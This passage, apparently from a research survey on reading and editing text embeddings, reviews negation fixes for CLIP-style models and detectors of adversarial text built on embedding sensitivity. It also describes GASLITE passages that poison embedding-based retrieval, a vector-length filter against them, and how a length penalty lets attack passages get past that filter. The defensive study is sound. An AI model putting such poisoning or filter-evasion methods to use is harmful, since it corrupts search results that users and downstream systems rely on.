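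The simple examples are not matched for wording, so the weights may partly favour coordinates that respond less to wording. The side effects were small by one measure, since the correlation between the models' scores and human similarity ratings fell by about one point with the new weights. Cao recommends using the weights only for tasks that depend on negation and keeping the original embeddings for everything else.

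A repair can also be less effective when the task changes, not just when the examples do. Kuan and Lee adjusted each caption's embedding by subtracting part of the embedding of the sound described as absent. With the same subtraction strength on both tasks, this improved multiple-choice accuracy far more than search. Testing the repair only on multiple-choice questions would have led someone to overestimate how much it helps search.

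*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a linear probe to tell captions from their negated versions inside CLIP's text encoder, then intervenes by moving the vectors along the probe's direction. Its test queries contain a negation and at most two objects, adjectives or actions, such as a supermarket scene with a cart but no cashier. These short queries isolate negation from other difficulties, but they don't show how well the method works on longer ones.

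Minimal pairs can also provide the data for decoding. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) compares BERT's embeddings of paired sentences coordinate by coordinate. For negation, 13 coordinates scored at least 0.8 on the paper's measure of importance, and the highest scored 0.9987. For pairs that differ by an antonym, more than 20 coordinates scored at least 0.8. Deleting the highest-scoring coordinate would probably leave negation readable from the others, so a test of whether the information is used should remove one or more whole directions.

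### Detecting adversarial inputs from their embeddings

Researchers have also combined the routes in the other direction, by reading embeddings to detect tampered text. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, studied attacks on classifiers built from RoBERTa and DeBERTa, such as swapping a word so that the classifier labels a negative film review positive. Their detector averages the classifier's final token vectors into one embedding, then replaces one word at a time with a mask token and measures the cosine distance the embedding moves. A small network uses the pattern over 20 words to classify the text as adversarial or not.

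Masking a word moved the embeddings of normal texts by 0.014 on average and those of adversarial texts by 0.028. With words chosen by gradient, the detector averaged 88.5 percent accuracy across 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model, ranging from 75.5 to 96.8 percent. All five results below 85 percent involved BERT-Attack, which substitutes words that fit the context.

Tuck and Verma say that adversarial texts move further because the changed words are unusually sensitive. But masking random words moved adversarial texts 1.88 times as far as normal ones, close to the 1.93 times for words chosen by gradient. This doesn't refute their explanation, because 20 random words from a short text will include many of the changed ones. The whole text might also be less stable, perhaps because the attacks introduce rare words and misspellings. The experiments included only attacks that fooled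 the classifier. Adding failed attacks, which contain similar edits, would show whether the method detects successful attacks or just edited text.

How well the detector works also depends on which attacks are in its training data. After training on misspellings, it had an F1 score of 0.943 on new misspellings but 0.649 on BERT-Attack. (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) If half the texts are adversarial, flagging every text would score higher, at 0.667. Training on BERT-Attack and testing on misspellings gave 0.862.

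The method would take little compute to try on an embedding model. Masking 20 words takes 21 embeddings per text, and masking five takes six. In Tuck and Verma's tests, masking five words preserved 98 percent of the performance at 50 words. But the attacks in those tests are designed to push a text across the boundary between two classes, while a GASLITE passage is designed to be close to a set of queries, so its embedding may not be unstable in the same way.

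For models that score by dot product, the length of the vector is an even simpler signal. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter on Contriever-MS that rejects any passage whose vector is longer than that of every genuine passage. It caught the ordinary GASLITE passages, ten of which had reached the top ten for nearly all held-out queries. When they added a penalty on vector length to the search, the new passages got past the filter but reached the top ten for only 9.6 percent of queries. The filter therefore removed most of the attack's success even against an attacker who had prepared for it, though a better search might recover some of that success.

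With access to the model's weights, a tester can also follow an attack from layer to layer. In 2024, researchers placed probes in each layer of an image classifier built on CLIP while an attack gradually changed a picture of a lemon until the classifier labelled it a tomato. The last layer's probe for round shapes switched from absent to present, while the probes in the first and middle layers hardly changed. These were preliminary observations on a few pictures, and the researchers were not sure that their probes detected the intended shapes. They suggest that an alarm could go off when probes in early and late layers give different results for a simple property. Anyone building one would first have to measure how often this happens with ordinary pictures.
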